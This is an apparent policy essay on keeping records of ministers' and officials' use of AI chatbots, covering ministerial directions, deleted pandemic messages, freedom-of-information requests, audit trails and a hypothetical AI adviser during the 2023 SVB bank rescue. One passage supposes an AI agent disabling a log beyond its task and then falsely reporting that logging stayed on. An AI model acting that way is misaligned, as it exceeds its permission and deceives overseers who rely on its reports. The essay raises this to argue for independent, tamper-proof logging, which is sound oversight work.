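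Ministers gave 104 known directions between 1990 and April 2024, or about three a year. The pandemic caused a sharp rise. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* counts seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of them for business support. By contrast, the government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, shows none published between 2011 and 2014. Prime ministers also give directions, and the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026) records one from February 2026 on the terms of the head of the civil service's departure.

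According to the Institute for Government, each direction may get less attention when there are many, though more directions do not necessarily mean worse policies. Some have stayed unpublished for months. The published figures are only a minimum because they exclude any confidential directions. When asked whether ministers had given any of these since July 2024, the Treasury minister James Murray replied that the government does not publish that information (Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*).

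The procedure has other gaps. It doesn't apply to tax cuts, such as those of September 2022, or to a decision to strike a target. Some officials worry that asking for a direction will damage their relationship with the minister. Others find that threatening to ask is enough to improve a proposal, but then the public never learns about the disagreement.

### The missing WhatsApp messages

Ministers and officials do much of their arguing by text message, and accounting officers don't record those arguments in formal letters. When the Covid inquiry asked for the WhatsApp messages of the people who ran Britain's response, it found large gaps. About 5,000 messages from the first half of 2020 were missing from Boris Johnson's phone. Johnson denied deleting them and said he did not know exactly why they had gone. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor during the pandemic, told the inquiry that he had changed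 phones several times and no longer had his messages. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, admitted deleting hers but said anything important was in the official record.

In her defence, Sturgeon described a common practice of copying the important points into a file and deleting the rest. But an inquiry may later examine the conduct of the same people who choose what to copy, and they cannot know what it will ask. A rude remark about a scientist might seem trivial in April 2020 but help explain in 2023 why a minister ignored that scientist's advice. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid handing over messages it considered irrelevant, and lost because the judges held that the inquiry's chair should decide what was relevant.

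The inquiry still recovered many conversations from other people's phones. This would not work for a minister's conversation with a chatbot, because no other person took part. If the minister deletes it, the only remaining copy is the supplier's, and the supplier may delete that within weeks.

### Asking for the prompts

Journalists and campaigners have tried to get chatbot conversations through freedom of information laws. The clearest success is still *New Scientist*'s request for Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts. The British government refused later, broader requests as "vexatious", which the law allows when a request would impose an excessive burden, even if the requester means no harm. The refusals may therefore reflect the breadth of the requests, and they do not establish that prompts are exempt.

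Requests have produced less in Germany, where two ministries denied that their ministers had used chatbots in their official roles. AlgorithmWatch searched public archives of earlier requests in Germany and Switzerland and found none as successful as *New Scientist*'s. When members of parliament from the opposition party Die Linke asked how the federal government was using AI, the reply in October 2025 largely referred to material that was already public.

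Germany's freedom of information act could cause further difficulty because it excludes drafts and notes that are not meant to become part of a file. A minister who uses a chatbot to structure loose thoughts could plausibly describe the whole conversation as a note.

### What the current rules cover

American law classifies a document as a record based on what it is about, regardless of where someone wrote it. Under the Federal Records Act, information in any form can be a record if an agency creates or receives it in the course of public business and it is worth keeping as evidence of what the agency did. The Presidential Records Act sets a similar rule for the president and White House staff. A cabinet secretary's conversation with a chatbot about a pending decision could therefore be a federal record, even if the secretary used a personal account.

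This would be harder to enforce. Both laws require officials who send official messages from a private account to copy them to an official one within 20 days. But they define electronic messages as those used for communicating "between individuals", so an official could argue that the 20-day rule does not cover exchanges with a chatbot. The general duty to keep records would still apply. Courts have also been reluctant to review how a president manages records.

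The White House budget office issued separate guidance on AI in April 2025. It requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and to test and supervise "high-impact" systems, but it does not cover national security systems. The public can learn from an inventory that an agency has a chatbot, but cannot see what anyone asked it.

The requirements in the European Union's AI Act depend on what a system is for. High-risk systems must log events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act names automation bias as something these people need to be aware of. The high-risk list includes systems that help public authorities examine asylum claims, decide who gets welfare benefits or carry out some kinds of police work, but it doesn't include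 policy advice to ministers. A system that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, and a supplier might claim that exemption for a tool that only writes summaries.

The Act also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a targeting system like America's Maven without keeping the logs that the Act requires of a welfare office.

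The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the duties begin.

Britain relies mostly on guidance. The government's AI Playbook of February 2025 tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Departments must also publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. These records cover what a tool does and who is responsible for it, but not individual conversations.

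| Rule | Does it cover a minister's private chatbot conversation about official business? |
|---|---|
| US Federal Records Act | Probably, for a cabinet secretary, but the 20-day copying rule may not apply |
| US Presidential Records Act | Probably, for the president and White House staff, with the same doubt |
| White House guidance on AI | No, it covers agencies' systems |
| EU AI Act | No, if the conversation is about general policy |
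| Britain's AI Playbook | Its advice is relevant, but it has no legal force |
| Britain's algorithmic transparency records | No, they describe tools |
| Britain's freedom of information law | Potentially, but someone has to ask, the conversation must still exist, and exemptions may apply |

The laws most likely to cover the conversation all depend on the minister having kept it. The EU's logging rules avoid this weakness because software creates the log, but they don't apply to this use.

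A government can also restrict what officials do with AI. In August 2026, Irish departments said that civil servants could use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). An official who breaks a rule like this has a strong reason not to keep a record.

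### Two proposals from 2026

In June 2026, AlgorithmWatch published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for people who use chatbots to inform political decisions. Helming and Marsh argue that checking an answer's facts is not enough, because two accurate answers can support different policies. They want users to treat each answer as a first draft that contains someone else's choices, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices.

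One named person is responsible for how a piece of work uses the chatbot, and another checks it. The first person tries different prompts, consults experts or other sources, and then writes a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what staff accepted and doubted, and whether they considered other ways of framing the issue. If the record does not show a real challenge where one was needed, the checker sends the work back. Tasks that cannot affect the argument, such as copying figures into a table, need no record.

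Helming and Marsh illustrate this with a fictional official, Alex, who is writing a ministerial briefing on traffic congestion. Before using a chatbot, Alex lists the people affected and the main trade-offs and sends the list to a manager. When Alex asks the chatbot for the "best" approach, it recommends charging drivers. When Alex asks how to limit costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. The manager can later use the list to see which ideas appeared only after Alex began using the chatbot.

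This early list may be the most useful part of the guidelines. It takes a few minutes, and the manager doesn't have to rely on Alex's memory of where an idea came from. The record written afterwards is less reliable, because people may not notice that a chatbot has changed how they see a problem. Helming and Marsh want managers to allow time for the checks even under pressure, but they don't explain how to fit the checks into an hour. The checker may also be someone more senior than the user, which is hard to arrange for a minister. They report no trial showing that the method improves decisions.

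*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), the other proposal, comes from Stellenbosch University in South Africa. It sets out five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. A named person must answer for each decision to which a model contributes. Policymakers should also disclose where and how they used the model, giving more detail the more it contributed to the substance rather than the language.

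Their own paper discloses that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticise the document, draft the summary table and edit the final text, while the argument and the responsibility are the researchers'. This is probably enough for readers of a short academic paper, but not for an inquiry into a government decision, because it doesn't name the model or show what the model changed.

Changes to wording are also hard to separate from changes to substance. Anyone writing a summary has to decide what to leave out, and a one-word edit from "may reduce costs" to "will reduce costs" could change a minister's mind. Public disclosure can reasonably be shorter for minor uses, but the department should keep the full record, because nobody knows at the time which edits will matter.

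### What a useful audit trail contains

Suppose an official uses an AI system to draft the options paper on grants for electric school buses. The table shows the records the department should keep, with invented examples.

| What to keep | Example | What a later reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier, the model, its version, and the date and time | Whether a known fault affected the answer |
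| Standing instructions | "Keep briefings under 300 words" | Whether the department caused an omission |
| Prompts | "The minister favours electric buses. What are the options?" | Whether the question invited flattery |
| Sources | Three cost studies, and a fourth that failed to load | Which evidence the model did not have |
| Full output | The whole answer, including a warning about battery costs | What the official could have known |
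| Rejected alternatives | Filters for the old diesel buses, with the reason for dropping them | Whether anyone considered a cheaper option |
| Human changes | The official deleted the battery warning | Whether a person or the model caused an error |
| Decision-maker | The minister's name, and the name of the official who checked the draft | Who has to answer for the decision |

Software can save the first five items without any effort from the official, but people have to supply most of the rest.

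The department needs the full output because it may not be able to recreate it. Fourie and colleagues explain that a model samples each fragment of text from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time. Warnings are also easy to lose. A record like this from April 2025 could settle the question about the Trump administration's tariff formula.

The simplest arrangement for ministers is an official chatbot account that saves conversations automatically. A minister who has used a private account could send the whole conversation to the department, just as British ministers are already supposed to report anything significant they hear at a dinner.

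People keep worse records in a crisis, so they may need someone else to keep records for them. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) tells departments to keep an audit trail of the decisions and approvals behind each item of spending. It suggests that crisis teams include "loggists", who write down every spending decision and the exact figures that senior staff approve. Accounting officers should also record how a lack of time or information affected their judgement. A loggist could easily also record which AI outputs the people in the room had read, and whether anyone had checked them.

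### Why a model cannot vouch for itself

If a model is asked afterwards why it gave its advice, its explanation could be plausible but wrong, because the model would generate it in the same way as it generated the advice. Some models also display their reasoning before they answer. This text is worth saving because it may contain clues, but the model wrote it too, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

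A model's report of its own actions can also be false. Suppose a department asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to speed up its document store, and the agent treats the request as permission to switch off the log. If the agent later reports that the log stayed on, anyone who relies on that report will believe the record is complete.

A model that only drafts briefings has fewer chances to cause this kind of trouble, but many office tools can now also search files and edit documents. Separate software should therefore write the log, and the model should not be able to change or delete it.

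### Objections to keeping all this

People may be less frank if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper. A minister might stop asking a chatbot naive or politically awkward questions, which are often the most useful, or ask them on a private account. A strict rule could therefore keep the most revealing conversations out of the record.

Departments can keep conversations without publishing them, however. British freedom of information law already allows them to withhold much of their discussion of policy if the public interest favours secrecy, and most government records reach the National Archives only after about 20 years. Ministerial directions work in a similar way. Parliament sees the objection and the order, but if MPs question the accounting officer about them, the officer is expected to explain the minister's course of action. HM Treasury says this respects ministers' right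 to frank advice and protects "the quality of internal debate". After a year or two, a department could also delete conversations unconnected with any decision. Some loss of candour would probably remain, and it is hard to measure.

Even a short extract from military or intelligence records can reveal a source or a target, but someone independent still needs to read them. Confidential ministerial directions go to auditors and committee chairs before the public sees them. Similarly, inspectors with security clearance could read targeting logs. For the strike on the school in Minab, a log of what Maven showed each reviewer, and for how long, could help investigators determine whether reviewers trusted the system too much or had too little time to check its output.

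The volume of records is manageable if software saves them. Redbox, the British government's former chatbot, handled 30,000 messages a week in 2025. If each message and its answer came to 1,000 words, a year's worth would take up about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. But reading a week's messages at one minute each would take 500 hours, or the full working time of 13 or 14 people. Departments should therefore save everything automatically but ask officials to write notes only when a chatbot could have affected the argument.

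Most of these records would go unread, as some of the pandemic's ministerial directions probably did. A random sample can reveal common faults, as with the asylum summaries. If 5% of AI-assisted briefings omit an important warning, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty briefing. But the sample will probably miss the one briefing a minister relies on for an emergency decision, so a named person needs to read that record before the minister decides.

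## The bank rescue of March 2023, and how an AI adviser could fit its procedure

In March 2023 American regulators had one weekend to decide whether to protect the depositors of two failed banks. The law allowed this only if two boards voted for it, the Treasury secretary agreed, and the reasons were put in writing. The regulators completed every step before the markets opened on Monday.

### From the run to the rescue

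Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each customer's deposits up to $250,000, and about 88% of the money at SVB was above that limit. On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. *Bank Oversight* (Barr 2023), Senate testimony by the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, explains that many customers knew one another through venture capital firms and "essentially acted together".

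Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday, leaving SVB with a cash balance of minus $958 million, according to Fortune (2023). They tried to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, as NBC Palm Springs' *Takeaways from the Senate hearing on recent bank failures* (2023) reports. Together the two sums equal about four-fifths of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022.

The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published a timeline that April.

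| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 10 March, 11:15 a.m. | California's regulator closes SVB, and the FDIC moves the insured deposits to a new bank |
| Friday, late afternoon | The Federal Reserve tells the FDIC that Signature Bank, in New York, is overdrawn |
| Saturday | Staff at both agencies start preparing the case for protecting all depositors |
| Sunday, 10:30 a.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen says in a television interview that she is working on help for depositors, but not a bailout of the banks' owners |
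| Sunday, 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets and approves the recommendation |
| Sunday, 5:00-5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board does the same |
| Sunday, 5:56 p.m. | Yellen approves |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce that they will protect every depositor at SVB and Signature, which New York's regulator has also closed |
| Monday 13 March | Both banks open under FDIC control, and the Treasury notifies Congress |

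Regulators feared that if SVB's customers lost money, large depositors at other banks would empty their accounts. They also feared that banks short of cash would then lend less, and that companies unable to access their deposits would miss payroll. Several other banks were already struggling to meet withdrawals on Friday, and some companies sold their claims on SVB for 90 cents on the dollar to pay their staff.

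### The systemic risk exception

In 2023, the rules required the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in whatever way cost its insurance fund least. It could not protect uninsured deposits if that increased the fund's losses. A company with $10 million at SVB would have received $250,000 straight away and a claim for the rest, which might have paid out in part and over time.

Congress created this least-cost rule in 1991, with an exception for when the cheapest method would endanger the wider economy. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) explains how the exception works.

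1. The FDIC's board recommends the exception in writing, with at least two-thirds of its members in favour.
2. The Federal Reserve Board does the same, also by two-thirds.
3. The Treasury secretary consults the president and decides two questions: whether the least-cost rule would have serious adverse effects on the economy or financial stability, and whether the proposed action would avoid or reduce them.
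4. The secretary documents the decision and keeps the papers for GAO.
5. The secretary notifies the relevant committees of Congress in writing, within three days.
6. The FDIC recovers any loss by charging banks.
7. GAO reviews the decision and reports to Congress.

Every step is set by law, unlike most of the testing inside the British government, which is customary. The FDIC's board has five seats, so when all are filled, two members can block a recommendation. The president must be consulted but cannot use the exception without the boards' recommendations.

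Officials had stretched this exception before. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, counts five uses in the financial crisis of 2008-2009, including two to justify programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks that have already failed and come under FDIC control.

### Were the votes a formality?

Both boards voted unanimously, but there are reasons to doubt that either could realistically have refused. Yellen was already talking about help for depositors three hours before the first vote. The FDIC's board took 20 minutes. The recommendations reached the Treasury during a period that ended 11 minutes before Yellen approved the exception.

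The two recommendations were also less independent than the separate votes made them seem, because the agencies' staff had exchanged drafts and worked from much of the same data. If both agencies had misread how fast deposits were leaving other banks, the second to vote would probably not have caught the mistake.

However, a short meeting can follow a long examination. Staff had spent more than a day collecting figures from banks and setting out why the cheapest method would be dangerous. Board members received this analysis and updates on the markets. Before the FDIC's meeting, its lawyers sent the papers to senior staff at the Treasury and two other regulators, and made the revisions they thought appropriate. Because a vote was required, staff had to write down a case that met the legal test, and this may have mattered more than the vote itself. The timeline does not show whether a board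 member's question changed the plan.

The formal route also limited the influence of people with an interest in the result. During the weekend Treasury staff met asset managers, venture capital representatives and a venture capital trade association, whose members stood to lose money. Members of Congress came under pressure too. Another Fortune report (2023) quotes Jake Auchincloss, a congressman from Massachusetts: "My phone started just exploding." Steve Hanke had put his case to President Suharto in private, but the investors' arguments reached officials who still had to persuade two boards, and nobody overruled or bypassed the official advice.

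### The cost and the reviews

The rescue protected uninsured depositors but not the failed banks' shareholders. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) estimated the loss from protecting those depositors at $16.7 billion, down from an earlier estimate of $19.2 billion. The FDIC charged 110 banking organisations that had each held more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits. They paid in eight quarterly instalments, the last due on 30 March 2026.

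The final figure could fall. SVB's former parent company claimed $1.71 billion from the FDIC, which had counted that sum as a loss. In August 2026, a judge rejected the claim (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*) and found that SVB's managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). If the FDIC has collected too much, it will deduct the excess from the banks' regular insurance payments.

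It is harder to say whether the rescue was necessary, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and stabilised the week after, and GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions likely helped. But GAO could not separate their effect from that of a Federal Reserve programme announced the same evening, which lent to banks for up to a year against safe bonds at their full face value. GAO also noted that expected stock market volatility rose less than it had several times in 2022.

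The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers". Two mid-sized banks posed little risk on their own, and others might have survived the withdrawals unaided. The rescue may also encourage moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the losses. Depositors who expect another rescue have less reason to check whether their bank is safe.

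GAO's sharpest criticism concerned the years before the weekend. The Federal Reserve's San Francisco staff knew that SVB managed its cash badly but never recommended a formal enforcement action. The FDIC rated Signature satisfactory overall from 2018 to 2021 and downgraded it the day before it failed. SVB did not send the FDIC a plan for its own failure until December 2022, and the plan listed no potential buyers. Signature's plan was not due until June 2023. Regulators therefore had to do work that weekend that the banks should have done in advance.

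Congress has since widened the later review. A section of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), which became law in July, requires a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision whenever officials use the exception, and gives GAO more to examine. An earlier version that the House passed, the U.S. Congress' *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act* (2025), gave GAO 60 days and the regulator 90 days to produce a first report, and required a second report from each later. Two reports make sense because the first can be written while memories are fresh, and the second once there is some evidence of the effects.

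### A hypothetical: the same weekend with an AI adviser

If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had had a capable AI adviser that weekend, it could have searched the filings of more than 4,000 banks for those with many uninsured deposits and large unrealised losses on their bonds. FDIC staff thought such banks were the most likely to lose investors' confidence. The adviser could also have given an opinion on whether to use the exception. The list of banks would be easy to check against the filings, but the opinion would need more care, and the table sets out one way to handle it. The times in the table are estimates that would have to be tested in a crisis exercise.

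| Step | Time | Failure it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials write a provisional view before seeing the AI's | 45 minutes | Officials adopt the AI's answer as their starting point | Design proposal |
| The AI receives the same evidence file | 30 minutes | Disagreements arise only because each side has different facts | Historical precedent, with mixed results |
| Staff change the framing and ask a second model | 45 minutes | The answer depends on the wording or on one model's fault | Experiments show the faults; the remedy is a design proposal |
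| A named official argues against the AI's advice | 60 minutes | Nobody feels responsible for objecting | Experiments with human and AI critics |
| Boards read the official and AI advice side by side | 30 minutes | AI advice reaches the boards disguised as official advice | Historical cases; some experiments on debate |
| Boards vote and record their reasons and dissents | 30 minutes | Nobody can later tell who decided, or why | Historical: the 2023 procedure required votes and a written record |
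| The measure expires unless the boards renew it | 15 minutes to draft | An emergency measure outlasts the emergency | Historical |

These steps take four and a quarter hours if done one after another. One team could load the file and question the models while another wrote the provisional view, and a lawyer could draft the expiry clause while the critic worked. This would cut the total to three and a quarter hours. If staff had started at 10 a.m. on Sunday, the Federal Reserve Board could have voted by 1:15 p.m., slightly before it actually met. The FDIC's board would have needed another hour for its own reading and vote, and it had most of the afternoon for them.

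The provisional view need only be a page giving a recommendation, the main reasons for it and what would change the writers' minds. Its benefit is unproven. In the West Point experiment, every cadet identified the aircraft before seeing any advice, so the experiment did not test whether answering first made them more careful. The page would at least let a later reader see what officials changed after reading the AI's answer.

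The evidence file would name banks that were losing deposits, and a leak could start another run, so the agencies would have to keep the model on their own secure systems. Sharing a file also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Team B had the same secret intelligence as the CIA in 1976 and was still wrong about Soviet bombers. Staff should ask the model what is missing from the file, since a gap would mislead both the officials and the model.

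A model's recommendation might depend on how staff frame the question. Suppose they ask how to stop the run, and the model recommends protecting every depositor. They then ask whether careful banks should pay for customers who ignored the insurance limit, and the model recommends protecting only part of each large deposit. Because the recommendation changed without any new evidence, the boards should give it little weight, though they could still consider the model's arguments. Federal Reserve staff did examine partial protection that weekend, and judged that large losses for depositors would still do significant harm.

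A second model's agreement would be modest reassurance, because models often make the same mistakes. The exception also requires votes from two boards, and if staff at both agencies consulted the same model, one error could affect both votes. Each agency should therefore use a different model and save its model's answer before discussing it with the other agency.

The critic could reasonably have argued that the new lending programme might be enough on its own, because it let healthy banks raise cash without selling bonds at a loss. Officials would have replied that the programme did nothing for SVB's customers who had to pay their staff that week. Board members would benefit from reading both arguments. GAO later had difficulty separating the effects of the two measures, which suggests that the question was serious. The agencies should choose a critic with actual doubts if they can find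 one, because staged dissent works less well.

The critic also has to check facts. If staff limit the AI's paper to ten sourced claims, one person can check them all in about 50 minutes while a colleague helps with the argument.

Expiry dates have the best historical support. The Federal Reserve's lending programme was initially set to accept new requests for about a year, and a guarantee of business accounts that began in 2008 ended when Congress let the authority for it lapse. But an expiry date would not have limited the rescue itself, because the FDIC could not take money back from customers who had already withdrawn it, and for an irreversible measure the debate before the vote matters more.

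Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and tired officials could turn each step into a formality, as critics might say happened with the votes in 2023. A crisis exercise with planted errors would show whether they do. If officials had only one hour, they should probably shorten the provisional view to a few sentences, keep the critic and the record, and drop the second model, because a human critic can question assumptions that both models share.

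### When there are only minutes

The regulators could deliberate partly because SVB was closed and the weekend had begun. On Thursday the bank was still open. If customers withdrew the $42 billion evenly over ten hours, they took out $70 million every minute. At that rate, they would have withdrawn almost $14 billion during a procedure lasting three and a quarter hours. If customers could move large sums at weekends, regulators could not count on the pause they had in 2023.

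When a decision cannot wait for the usual procedure, officials can use that procedure to approve a rule for such decisions in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Federal Reserve agreed to let a duty officer lend a solvent bank up to $10 billion for 24 hours against government bonds. An AI adviser could monitor payments and recommend such a loan, but could not raise the limit or accept weaker security. The loan would end the next day unless the board renewed it, and the auditors would receive the log automatically. Before adopting the rule, the board would have weeks to debate the figures and hear objections to the whole idea.

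A rule agreed in advance can still use the wrong trigger. American law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, but capital often falls only after the trouble has started. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices, but they had not adopted any when SVB failed. Any AI adviser also needs testing under realistic deadlines, as Kenneth Payne's nuclear games suggest.

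Irreversible actions, such as a warship firing a missile at an aircraft, need tighter limits than a central bank loan, which the bank can let lapse the next day. Commanders would have to settle in advance what evidence a crew needs before firing, and what the crew should do if it disagrees with the computer, as happened on the *Vincennes*. Waiting is not always safe either, because the aircraft may be hostile, so commanders also have to decide beforehand whether they are more willing to risk hitting an airliner or failing to stop an attack.
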